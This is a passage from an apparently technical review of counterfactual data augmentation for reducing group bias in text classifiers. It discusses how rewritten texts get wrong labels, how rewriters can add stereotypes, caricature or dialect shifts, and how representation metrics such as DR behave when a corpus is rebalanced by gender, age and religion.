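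These failure rates do not apply to CDA, where an edit too small to change the label does no harm. Flan-T5's failed edit means the same as "Women are more willing to take risks than men", so in CDA it would have been a correct gender swap with the right label. But in both settings the prompt shows only what the model was asked to write, so a person or a program has to check the text to find out whether the label is right.

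### Checking the label

The simplest check looks for required words, as LGSA does with "cash". This check fails on "That's so straight", which keeps every word of "That's so gay" except the one that made the original an insult.

Another option is a classifier trained for the task, but high accuracy on ordinary texts does not make it a good judge of rewrites. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used five language models to make label-changing edits of news articles, film reviews and inference pairs, then compared the verdicts of 15 judge models with those of 90 people. Task-trained classifiers were generally the most accurate on the original data, but they were furthest from the human verdicts about twice as often as they were closest. General models from a different family than the rewriter were closest about twice as often as they were furthest.

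Even the best judge's estimate of the share of edits that succeeded differed from the human estimate by about 23 percentage points on average. The human standard is also uncertain, because the participants agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Yet the study counted every sampled inference edit by every model as a success, which is surprising for such a hard task.

A general model can also check whether a label still holds after an edit, which is closer to what CDA needs. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), GPT-4o removes misleading patterns from a text, such as a negation that a classifier relies on, and Qwen3-32B then checks whether the original label still holds. On 1,350 inference items from a dataset chosen for human disagreement, Qwen accepted 73% of the correct labels and rejected 84% of the wrong ones.

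The results on ordinary data were better. A graduate-level reader checked 100 accepted edits and found the right label in 45 of 50 inference pairs and 49 of 50 online comments. The five inference failures were borderline cases, such as an edit that softened "never" to "rarely".

A model can also filter out texts whose label depends on the group, but it may remove far too many or too few. For *DiversityMedQA*, Rawat, Moon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to judge which of 1,273 medical exam questions had an answer that depended on the patient's gender or ethnicity. It flagged 602 for gender and 608 for ethnicity. Ethnicity seems very unlikely to decide the answer to almost half of the questions, so GPT-4 probably discarded many good ones. The team, which included no medical professionals, acknowledges that some unsuitable questions may also have remained.

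In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) used a language model to insert different identities into data for a safety classifier and copied the original labels to the new texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro then corrected errors and flagged rewrites that no longer made sense. For example, a question about an LGBTQ+ bar became "How can I find a cool straight bar?", which could sound exclusionary. After a manual review, the team removed only 43 of about 16,000 examples. The small number of removals is weak evidence that the other labels were right, because the review depended on Gemini to flag the problems.

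People cannot agree on a correct label for some texts. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities about posts containing slurs that their communities have reclaimed. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The study was small, with 100 texts and six to nine annotators per slur, and the annotators saw neither the author's profile nor the surrounding conversation. Dorn and colleagues measured much higher agreement (a kappa of 0.76), although they also dropped 88 texts that had received opposite judgments. A majority vote can turn such a split into a single label, which CDA then copies as if it were certain.

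### When the checker shares the bias

The classifier that CDA is meant to correct is a bad choice for checking labels, though it may be the easiest to use. Garg and colleagues' original classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. If a team rewrites the second sentence as the first and uses this classifier to check whether "non-toxic" still applies, the classifier will reject a correct rewrite, which is the kind of example it needs to be trained on. Most of the texts that pass are texts it already classifies correctly, so training on them changes little. Parihar and colleagues' uncertainty filter has a related weakness, because the model they want to debias also determines which rewrites they discard.

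A separate checker avoids this problem only if it lacks the same bias. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a system that generates a response meant to deserve the opposite label. A separate model compares it with the original response in both orders, and the system keeps the pair only if both verdicts fit the original label. Checking both orders guards against a preference for whichever response comes first, but a bias about a group would affect both verdicts in the same way.

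Wang and Song found such a bias in current models. They tested four language models from Chinese developers, each with a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on HateCheck as a whole. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful texts and its accuracy on harmless ones. On the 421 templates identical for all groups, Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. The gap for DeepSeek Flash was 4.4 points. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

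If Hy4 checked counterfactuals, it would reject some posts about women for which the copied label "hateful" was correct. The data would then contain too few hateful posts about women, and a classifier trained on it could also fail to recognize such posts as hateful.

The obvious fixes did not solve the problem. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gaps fell to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but changes this small could be due to chance. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A confidence threshold would not help either, because the models were about as confident in their errors about women as in their other errors.

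Having several models vote is also not fully reliable, because a vote can't correct a mistake they all make. All four models mislabeled the same 26 HateCheck texts, although independent errors would have produced only about three shared errors. Most of these texts contained abuse aimed at individuals or at people outside the protected groups, which the models label as hate speech but HateCheck does not.

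Reclaimed slurs cause a similar problem for Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity classifier. Chance and colleagues compared its scores for posts containing the n-word with the share of Black annotators who wanted a moderation system to report each post. The average difference was 0.14 when the annotators assumed that the author was not Black, but 0.42 when they assumed that the author was Black. If used to check labels, Perspective would tend to reject correct rewrites in which Black people use the word among themselves.

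Before using a checker, a team can test it for such biases by comparing its error rates for each group. The test texts need to have known labels and be identical except for the group.

### What a low error rate can hide

CDA often adds most of its new text to one small group, so the wrong labels end up there too. Suppose a minority group has 1,000 real texts, all correctly labelled, and CDA adds 4,000 generated ones, 4% of which have the wrong label. The group now has 160 wrong labels in 5,000 texts, or 3.2%. If the corpus also contains 45,000 correctly labelled texts about other people, the overall error rate is only 0.32%, even though all the errors are in texts about the minority.

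The errors may also all go in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 of the group's 5,000 texts are labeled "toxic", and all 160 errors are harmless texts among them. Then 16% of the group's "toxic" examples are mislabeled, and a classifier could learn from them that ordinary remarks about the group are toxic.

A checker can reduce the error rate. In another illustrative case, a team has 10,000 candidate texts, again with 4% wrong labels. Its checker catches 70% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the good texts:

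| | Correct label | Wrong label | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9,600 | 400 | 4.0% |
| Rejected | 960 | 280 | 22.6% |
| Kept | 8,640 | 120 | 1.4% |

The checker rejected 960 texts that had the right label, more than three quarters of all its rejections. If these are a random sample of the correctly labeled texts, the team can replace them by generating more. But suppose 1,200 of the correctly labeled texts are harmless comments containing the word "gay", and half of the 960 come from this group. The checker then discards 40% of these comments but only about 6% of the other correctly labeled texts. The error rate still falls to 1.4%, but the data loses many of the examples that could correct the bias.

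Repeated attempts can also let errors through. UNMASK sends a rejected text back to the rewriter with feedback. *iFlip* (2026) also uses repeated feedback, which increased the rate of successful label changes by 52.8% on average but took much more computing time. Retrying helps when the rewriter has made a mistake it can fix. With an asymmetric pair, however, the copied label is wrong for every good rewrite. A checker that misses 30% of errors would accept at least one of three such attempts about 66% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

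Human reviews often cover only accepted texts, as in LGSA and UNMASK. These reviews can catch wrong labels the checker missed, but not good texts it rejected. To find those, reviewers also need to read a sample of the rejected texts for each group and label.

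## Bias safety: how rewriting can bring in new stereotypes

A rewrite can keep the facts and label of its source and still be unfair to the group it now describes. If "Mark Evans leads a team of six" becomes "Mary Evans, a devoted mother, leads a team of six with warmth", the rewrite has added a stereotype. A reader can spot it from the new sentence alone. Bias safety means that a rewrite adds no stereotypes, hostility or caricature.

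It also applies to the rewrites as a set, because harmless texts can add up to a stereotype. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* makes a similar distinction between explicit stereotypes, which a single sentence can express, and implicit ones, which appear only across a dataset. Suppose a team rewrites 1,000 job references for men as references for women, and 1,000 for women as references for men, then counts how many contain the word "caring":

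| Rewrites | "Caring" in the sources | "Caring" in the rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men rewritten as women | 40 | 90 |
| 1,000 women rewritten as men | 60 | 55 |

Calling a woman caring is unobjectionable, so each of the 90 references would pass if checked individually. But if the team trains on originals and rewrites together, "caring" appears in 150 of the 2,000 references for women and 95 of the 2,000 for men. If the rewriter had left the word alone, it would appear in 100 of each. The word was 1.5 times as common for women before the augmentation and is 1.6 times as common after it, so the rewriter's changes have cancelled the whole benefit of the augmentation.

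A set of texts can also be fair when one of them, read alone, is not. Correctly swapping the gender in "My brother can't park" gives "My sister can't park", which repeats an old joke about women drivers. If the original stays in the corpus, the same complaint appears once about each sex. A filter that deleted the rewritten sentence would remove this balance by leaving only the complaint about the brother.

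### Details the source did not contain

A model that rewrites text without adding details has few chances to introduce a stereotype. The risk grows when the model is prompted to add material, as in Context-CDA, because it must then choose details that seem to fit the person.

Medical texts show how skewed such choices can be. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, for short descriptions of patients with a given disease. They ran ten prompts 100 times each per disease and counted the women. The GPT-4 figures come from an earlier study that they cite:

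| Disease | Model | Women among generated patients | Women among real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | GPT-4 | 97% | about 66% |
| Sarcoidosis | GPT-4 | 97% | about 64% |
| Sarcoidosis | OLMo | 98% | about 64% |
| Multiple sclerosis | GPT-4 | 96% | about 76% |
| Multiple sclerosis | OLMo | 94% | about 76% |

The models greatly exaggerated a real sex difference in rheumatoid arthritis. GPT-4 generated about 32 women with the disease for every man, while the true ratio is about two to one. Both models also overrepresented Black patients in sarcoidosis cases and Asian patients in hepatitis B cases.

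In these tests the model picked a group to suit the disease, whereas a rewriter receives the group and picks the details. But the association probably works in both directions, so a rewriter that had to invent a medical history would give arthritis to women far more often than to men.

Models associate other traits with particular groups in the same way. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had five models invent people to match answers to personality questionnaires. The invented people were mostly young, educated, white, heterosexual and Western. But when the researchers set the answers to the maximum for psychoticism, a trait that includes hostility and coldness, several models overrepresented non-binary and LGBTQ+ people.

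A model has to invent even more when it writes fiction. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) found that generated stories about minorities dwelt on pain and exclusion. In one story, others condemn a bisexual character as "a threat to the village's morals". One such story may be good fiction, but a corpus in which bisexual people mostly suffer would teach a model that suffering is typical of them.

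### Caricature

A caricature exaggerates whatever sets a group apart. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) looked for caricature in 2,700 first-person descriptions of imaginary people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these for 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity, from prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." For Black and white people, the researchers also had descriptions human volunteers wrote from the same prompt.

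The generated descriptions contained more words from published lists of racial stereotypes than the human-written ones did, but only positive-sounding words, such as "tall" and "athletic". The lists also missed many stereotypes. A comparison of word frequencies between groups found "petite" and "almond-shaped" for Asian women, "resilience" for Black women, and "heritage" and "culture" for several non-white groups. Descriptions of white men had everyday details, such as skin that reddens in the sun.

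Some of the words that distinguish a group contradict a stereotype about it. In GPT-3.5's text, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. The researchers suspect that attempts to reduce bias caused this. Praising independence only in women suggests that it is remarkable in a woman, much as "articulate" can be a backhanded compliment.

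The same first author and two other colleagues then built a measure of caricature. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, had GPT-4 write online comments and interview answers as members of various groups, with 100 outputs for each combination of group and topic. Their measure has two parts. The first, individuation, is how accurately a classifier can tell a group's comments from those of an unspecified "person". The second, exaggeration, is how far the comments have moved from the topic towards the group:

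exaggeration = (s − t) / (p − t)

All three values measure how close a set of comments is to the group's typical vocabulary rather than the topic's. The value s is for the comments being tested, t is for comments on the same topic by an unspecified person, and p is for comments by the group on no particular topic. If t is 0.1, p is 0.5 and s is 0.2, the score is 0.25, because s is a quarter of the way from t to p. In one example near the high end of the scale, GPT-4 was asked to comment on computers and electronics as a non-binary person and wrote mainly about identity.

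In the forum comments, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative people. It was low for women, but the measure doesn't count stereotypes that are already part of a group's default text. For example, when GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no set topic, it praised a new vacuum cleaner. A low score therefore can't prove that a text is free of stereotypes.

### Flattening

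When language models write as members of a group, they tend to leave out the disagreements that real members have with each other. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 groups in the United States. The study collected 100 answers from each group and each model to each of several open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. Some of the people answered as themselves and others as members of a group they did not belong to.

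Nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every group and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically fell into only three. Models writing as non-binary people repeatedly wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, while one non-binary participant described using both "he" and "they". More randomness did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

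The generated answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than members' own accounts. On the question about life in America, this was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. One model's answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, opened with regret at not being able to "visually observe" the border. The researchers argue that online text rarely states its author's group but often names groups when discussing them, so models mostly learn to associate "blind person" with what others write about blind people.

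If this is right, a name should work better than a label, since names appear next to what people write. Names such as Darnell Pierre brought the answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups had written, with some exceptions. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) also reports fewer stereotyped self-descriptions when a prompt conveys the group through a last name. For CDA, this favours changing "Mark" to a name that suggests another group over inserting "a Black man".

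*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats erasure, where models leave a group out, and stereotyping, where they mention it only in fixed roles, as two forms of the same uniformity. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) directly reduces erasure by adding mentions of the group, but if those mentions are all alike, it replaces erasure with stereotyping.

### Tone, dialect and personal style

A rewriter can also change a text's tone. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had three models write life-story interviews as African Americans and compared them with 272 real interviews. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, sentences from the real interviews averaged 0.135, while GPT-4o-mini's averaged 0.260. The other two models, Llama and Gemma, were close to the human average.

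The interviews were cheerful in tone but still contained stereotypes. The researchers read ten from each model and often found poverty, street violence and single-parent homes, with basketball or the army as the way out. They also found pride in Black history and characters who mentored younger people. Generated tweets about everyday subjects were mostly unobjectionable, which suggests that asking for a life story led to the clichés.

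The dialect was inaccurate too. African American English uses "be" for habitual actions, so "he be doing too much" means he always does too much. Llama used this form only 14% as often as real speakers did.

Models also tend to remove the dialect when they continue a text that already uses it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on pairs of continuations, one in standard English and one in dialect. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Overall, all six tended to prefer standard English even after text in dialect. The change can also affect labels. The models gave the two versions of a tweet different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of cases.

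Automatic translation between African American English and standard English has probably improved. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models routinely lost the meaning and tone of such text. In the 2026 study, a newer Gemini model translated 17,479 tweets into standard English and back, and the results were very similar to the originals by BERTScore. Three native speakers judged whether the meaning had survived in 2,000 examples. All three agreed on 91.3% of them, but that figure doesn't show how many translations were good.

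In counterfactual data augmentation, how a rewrite should treat dialect depends on which attribute it changes. If it changes the writer of a tweet in African American English from a man to a woman, the dialect should stay. If it changes the writer of a standard English text from white to Black, adding dialect would be a caricature, since many Black people write standard English, especially in a CV. Changing the writer of a dialect text to white is harder, because the dialect is both a clue to the original group and part of the writer's voice.

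Even a request to polish a text can change who seems to have written it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, collected texts by people whose age, gender, politics or personality they knew. They trained classifiers to infer these traits from the originals, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite the texts, and applied the same classifiers to the results. F1, the score in the table, combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right:

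| Trait of the author | F1 on originals | F1 on rewrites | F1 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |

The rewriting removed some clues about the authors, and the classifiers' new errors mostly went in one direction. They judged authors to be older, less empathic, more often male and more often Democrats than they were. The shift was large for age and party and small for gender. Part of it may have occurred because the classifiers were trained only on original texts.

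These are traits of the writer, whereas CDA usually changes the person a text describes. In a first-person text, the writer and the person described are the same. If a rewriter turns a father's blog post into a mother's and also makes the style more typical of older men, the corpus gains a text that mentions a woman but doesn't sound like one wrote it. The rewrites also sounded more alike. When Llama 3 rephrased Reddit stories, the variance in writing complexity fell by half.

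### Whether a source text limits invention

Supporters of counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) can fairly object that most of these studies asked models to write text from scratch. A model that rewrites a real text has less to invent, because the text already contains details such as a job, a family and an opinion. Different CVs should also produce different rewrites, which limits the tendency to portray members of a group as alike.

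Several results suggest that models show less bias when they work from a given text. In Cheng and colleagues' *CoMPosT*, exaggeration fell as topics became more specific, and a source text gives the model a very specific topic. Wang and colleagues found little difference between groups when the models only had to judge or rephrase a given sentence. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch and found bias by gender, age and background when the models had to choose between people, but not when they summarised a text about someone.

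Ahsan and colleagues copied OLMo's internal signal for "male" into its processing of a prompt about multiple sclerosis. The patient changed from Sarah Johnson, aged 42, to John Smith, aged 45, but still had high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. This is one chosen example, but it shows that a model can change a patient's gender without inventing a new medical history.

*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), a study of generated reference letters, is the closest comparison of writing with and without a source. Models relied on gender stereotypes when they had too little information about the candidate. Providing a biography did not fully prevent this, because the letters also contained invented passages that differed between male and female candidates with the same original biography.

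Sourati and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against the objection, since their models had complete source texts and neutral instructions. By their measure, the meaning barely changed, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95, but the apparent authors changed. A source text therefore seems to restrain the content of a rewrite more than its style. It offers much less protection when the prompt also asks for extra context. None of these studies changed the group in a large set of real texts and then counted the traits the rewriter added, so the size of the risk in ordinary CDA is still unknown.

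### Instructions against stereotypes

The simplest defence is to forbid stereotypes in the prompt, as LGSA does, but what counts as a stereotype then depends on the model. Luo and colleagues' rule against adding anything about the people is easier to follow and to check, and it would exclude the devoted mother without requiring a definition of a stereotype.

Rewriting instructions can also contain mistakes. *Say It Another Way* (2025) includes a prompt for converting text into African American English. The prompt forbids cultural stereotypes and forced slang, and correctly describes "be" as marking habits. But its example turns "I am at the office" into "I be at the office", which changes the meaning to "I am usually at the office".

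Banning stereotypes can also work against the purpose of CDA. *Acmite* (2026) has a model check and rewrite stereotyped answers, and its instructions also forbid reverse stereotypes, which might prevent the "independent woman" problem. In one of its worked examples, a nurse described through maternal warmth becomes a professional who responds to an emergency. In another, a woman who reports to a male boss becomes a person of unstated gender, which removes the stereotype but also the mention of a woman.

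*Discrimination by LLMs* reports that such instructions reduced bias much more in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5. For dialect, directly adjusting a model's internal activity worked better than prompting. It improved the match with the user's dialect about twice as much as the next-best method tested.

### Filters for toxicity and stereotypes

Toxicity filters detect insults and threats, but most of the stereotypes described here are compliments. The self-descriptions in *Marked Personas* had an average sentiment of 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a toxicity filter would let nearly all of them through.

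Stereotype detectors have a more suitable target. The one in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* works in two steps. A small model first flags any sentence that might contain a stereotype. A larger model then notes features such as whether the sentence generalises about a whole group, and a formula turns these into a strength score from 0 to 1. The researchers compared it with other tools on 237 simple benchmark sentences and 134 sentences from natural text:

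| Tool | Accuracy on benchmark sentences | Accuracy on natural sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety filter | 76.5% | 68.7% |
| Perspective API, identity attacks | 83.7% | 67.2% |
| ALBERT-V2, a trained stereotype classifier | 93.4% | 58.2% |
| New detector, first step only | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| New detector, both steps | 93.1% | 79.9% |

Every tool did worse on natural text, and performance fell most for the classifier trained partly on the benchmark. Even the 79.9% may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on these sentences. But they picked the 134 sentences partly by how much the tools disagreed, so the sample may be harder than ordinary text.

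The detector also raises many false alarms, for instance when a sentence mentions a stereotype in order to deny it. As with label checks, false alarms can outnumber correct rejections. If 200 of 10,000 rewrites contain a stereotype and a detector is right 80% of the time on both harmful and harmless rewrites, it catches 160 harmful rewrites and wrongly flags 1,960 harmless ones. The detector can also miss a stereotype that spans two sentences, such as "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers."

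In that system, the detector runs before the word replacement and removes stereotyped sources. Afterwards, a model checks the new sentences only for grammar and factual accuracy. "My brother can't park" could therefore pass as a source and enter the corpus as "My sister can't park". Moving the detector to the end would catch some of these sentences, but no detector that checks texts one at a time can show that "caring" has become too common.

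### Comparing word frequencies across the set

To find such patterns, a team has to compare the groups' texts as a whole. Cheng and colleagues' *Marked Personas* used a version of the log-odds ratio. If a word appears in a of n texts about one group and b of m texts about another, then

δ = log(a / (n − a)) − log(b / (m − b))

A value of 0 means the word is equally common in both. In the rewritten references, "caring" appears in 90 of 1,000 about women and 55 of 1,000 about men, so δ is 0.53. Dividing δ by its standard error of 0.18 gives a z-score of 3.0. Scores above 1.96 are unlikely to arise by chance for a single word. The published version counts each use of a word instead of each text containing it, and adds background frequencies from the other texts so a rare word doesn't get an extreme score from a few uses.

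For CDA, this comparison must also account for the source texts, because the rewrites about women come from texts about men. "Caring" appeared in 40 of the sources about men and 60 of the sources about women. A perfectly faithful rewriter would produce a δ of −0.43 and a z-score of −2.0, and the team might wrongly conclude that it associates caring with men. A rewriter that added the word to 20 texts about women and none about men would score 0 and seem harmless. Comparing each set of rewrites with its own sources avoids both errors. Here, the count rose from 40 to 90 in the rewrites about women and fell from 60 to 55 in the rewrites about men.

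Testing 5,000 words will also produce up to about 250 scores beyond ±1.96 by chance alone, so a team needs a stricter threshold or a second sample to confirm the results. Grouping words into categories reduces the number of tests and picks up synonyms. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) does this for targeted messages, with categories such as ability, leadership, masculine and feminine. But its ability and masculine lists both include the stem "analy*", which covers words such as "analytical", so praise for a woman's analysis would count as masculine language.

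A classifier can look for combinations of words instead. Cheng and colleagues removed names for groups, pronouns and similar clues from the self-descriptions, and a simple classifier still identified the group with 96% accuracy in GPT-4's text. In CDA, differences between the source texts could explain part of such a result, so the classifier also needs to be tested on the originals for comparison.

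People still have to decide which differences matter. "Maternity" will be more common in rewrites about women for good reason. "Resilience" sounds positive, but it suggests a stereotype when it appears mainly in texts about Black women.

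## How far a corpus can be rebalanced before quality gives way

Even a team with a perfect rewriter would have to decide when to stop. A corpus can be balanced in at least four senses:

1. Every group gets the same number of mentions.
2. Each group's share of the mentions matches its share of some population.
3. Each label is equally common in the texts about every group.
4. Members of each group wrote a fair share of the texts.

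Mentioning two groups equally often doesn't guarantee that their label rates are equal. In the invented set of 200 résumés, 140 use "he" and 60 use "she", so changing 40 from "he" to "she" gives 100 of each. If all 40 are labeled "rejected", the share labeled "hired" becomes 90% for "he" and 10% for "she", a wider gap than the original 64% and 17%. If all 40 are labeled "hired", both shares become 50%. For this reason, Karri and Mallireddy count both the texts about each group and the labels within it before they generate anything.

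Matching a corpus to population shares requires choosing a population. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system for prompts to generative models in which the user makes this choice. Given "a doctor" and a country, a language model looks up the statistics and writes prompts for Black, Asian and white doctors in matching proportions. No such statistics exist for "a happy person", and the model has to return none. Most sentences in a training corpus also lack statistics to match.

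The choice of target can determine whether mentions of a group are added or removed. Jews are about 0.2% of the world's population, but in one corpus Judaism receives 15% of the mentions of five religions. Giving each religion an equal 20% would require adding mentions of Judaism, while matching world population shares would require removing nearly all of them.

Rewriting can help with the first three kinds of balance, but it can't add authors from underrepresented groups. If a model rewrites a Christian's account of a wedding as a Hindu's, the corpus gains a mention of Hindus but no Hindu author. A team can sample existing texts by Hindu authors more often, but that only repeats the same people's writing. To add new authors, it has to collect more text.

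### Measuring equal mentions

GC-CDA's target is a Demographic Representation score (DR) of 0, which means equal mentions. For M groups, where cᵢ is the number of words referring to group i and C is the total for all groups,

DR = ½ Σᵢ |cᵢ/C − 1/M|

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* applies this to Small Heap, a sample of 50 million tokens from web pages, news and Wikipedia. The sample contains 235,461 listed words for women (28.4%) and 592,243 for men (71.6%), so DR is ½(0.216 + 0.216) = 0.216. To reach balance, the same share of mentions, about 178,000, would have to move from men to women.

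With M groups, the score is highest when one group has all the mentions. That group is then 1 − 1/M above its equal share, and the others are below theirs by the same total, so the maximum is 1 − 1/M. The paper gives the maximum as 1/M, which is correct only for two groups. Its scores exceed that limit for age (0.355 with three groups) and religion (0.409 with five). Using the correct maximums, the corpus is at 43% of the worst possible score for gender (0.5), 53% for age (0.67) and 51% for religion (0.8).

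DR depends little on the length of the word lists. For gender, the 30 most frequent words on each list almost determine the result. But DR misses people whom the text doesn't label. The list for middle age has only 19 words, compared with 83 for youth and 81 for old age, partly because words such as "parent" fit several ages. Writers also seldom call a 45-year-old "middle-aged", so some of the apparent shortage of middle-aged people probably reflects how people write about age.

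DR can also fall without any new mentions of the smaller group. In a version of Small Heap with many gendered words replaced by neutral ones, DR is 0.145, even though both women and men are mentioned fewer times than before.

### What rewriting did to a real corpus

The researchers compared plain word substitution with GC-CDA, their system in which a model helps to choose words and checks the new sentences. One person then judged 100 sentences for each attribute:

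| Attribute | Method | Sentences changed | DR before and after | Reduction in DR | Decisions judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Plain substitution | 189,667 | 0.216 → 0.121 | 44% | 40% |
| Gender | GC-CDA | 80,279 | 0.216 → 0.080 | 63% | 77% |
| Age | Plain substitution | 18,056 | 0.355 → 0.054 | 85% | 23% |
| Age | GC-CDA | 1,306 | 0.355 → 0.334 | 6% | 78% |
| Religion | Plain substitution | 6,124 | 0.409 → 0.217 | 47% | 6% |
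| Religion | GC-CDA | 1,216 | 0.409 → 0.378 | 7% | 46% |

For gender, GC-CDA did better on both counts with fewer than half as many changes, probably because plain substitution overshot. Plain substitution changed 189,667 sentences, each of which moved at least one mention from men to women, but balance required moving only about 178,000. DR doesn't show which group is ahead, but given these numbers, plain substitution's final DR of 0.121 most likely means that women had about 62% of the mentions. After GC-CDA, men still had about 58%.

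The large reduction for age was partly luck. Plain substitution changes each eligible sentence with a probability of one half. Young people had 69% of the mentions, and changing half of those would leave about 34%, almost exactly the third that balance requires.

The last column of the table needs more caution than the others. It also counts a decision as correct when the system rightly leaves a sentence unchanged. GC-CDA changed only about 2% of the age sentences, so if the sample reflected this, the sample behind the 78% contained only about two rewrites. With samples of just 100 sentences, a result of 46% is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 56%. There was also only one rater, so there is no way to tell how often a second would have disagreed.

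The paper reports that GC-CDA was correct more than 70% of the time, but for religion more than half of its decisions were wrong. The comparison between the methods is still informative, because the gaps of 37 to 55 percentage points are too large to be sampling error.

### Why gender is easier than age or religion

Writers often have to choose a pronoun even when gender is irrelevant. In "The engineer said she would review the code", "he" would work just as well. Writers rarely mention someone's age or religion unless it matters. In Small Heap, about 510,000 sentences contain a listed word for gender, compared with 55,000 for age and 22,000 for religion.

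One of the religion sentences concerns a teacher who, according to supporters, lost her job at a Catholic school after naming her female partner in an obituary. The school's religion is central to the story. Plain substitution made the school a "muni" school, and GC-CDA made it a Hindu one. The Hindu version is grammatical but attributes the dismissal to a different religion. In another sentence, someone recalls a special relationship with fans, "especially the kids". The two methods changed the kids to "the over-70s" and "the elderly".

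GC-CDA's instructions contain a similar mistake. They recommend changing "The Buddhist monk meditated daily" to "The Jewish monk meditated daily", although monks play almost no part in Judaism. A good rewrite would have to change "monk" too, and perhaps the meditation, leaving little of the original sentence.

### How much text has to be convertible

The counts also show how much usable text a full rebalancing would need. If the largest group has a share p of the mentions and no other group is above its equal share, a team that replaces originals has to convert this fraction of the largest group's mentions:

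(p − 1/M) / p

| | Gender | Age | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group | Men, 72% | Young people, 69% | Christians, 61% |
| Share of its mentions to convert | 30% | 52% | 67% |
| Smallest group | Women | Middle-aged people | Buddhists |
| Share of its mentions that would then come from rewrites | 43% | 66% | 93% |

To mention each religion equally often, the corpus would need two thirds of its mentions of Christianity changed to other religions, and the text would have to make sense after the change. Even if it did, 93% of the text about Buddhists would have been originally written about Christians. The corpus would mention Buddhists as often as Christians but contain hardly any more information about Buddhism than before.

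Keeping the originals and adding rewrites makes this worse. To bring every religion up to the 16,725 mentions of Christianity, a team would need about 56,000 new mentions, or more than three rewrites for each existing mention. Almost 98% of the mentions of Buddhism would then come from rewrites.

GC-CDA would not balance the religions even if every rewrite were perfect, because it divides the surplus evenly among the other groups, even those already close to an equal share. Based on the published counts, Islam would rise to 30% of the mentions and Judaism to 26%, while Buddhism would reach only 12%. DR would stop at about 0.16. Filling the smallest groups first would avoid this imbalance.

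### Where the requirements conflict

DR does not measure whether a text has been fully converted. Changing "her" to "his" in Mary Evans's CV moves one mention from women to men, but changing her name and college as well has no further effect on DR, because neither is on the word lists. The incomplete version also scores higher on similarity measures such as BLEU, because fewer words have changed. A team that aims for a low DR and high similarity could therefore fill its corpus with texts that pair women's names with male pronouns.

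A rewriter that always picks the safest word makes the new texts alike. If every old person is "elderly", the word becomes a sign of rewritten text. GC-CDA adds variety by picking words at random, but the options in its instructions include "geezer", "curmudgeon" and "wrinkly" for old people, and a word for Jews that is often used as a slur. "The young researcher presented innovative findings" could become "The wrinkly researcher presented innovative findings", which is no longer clearly a compliment, so the original label may not fit. The final check could let this through. Removing insulting words from the lists would help but would reduce variety somewhat.

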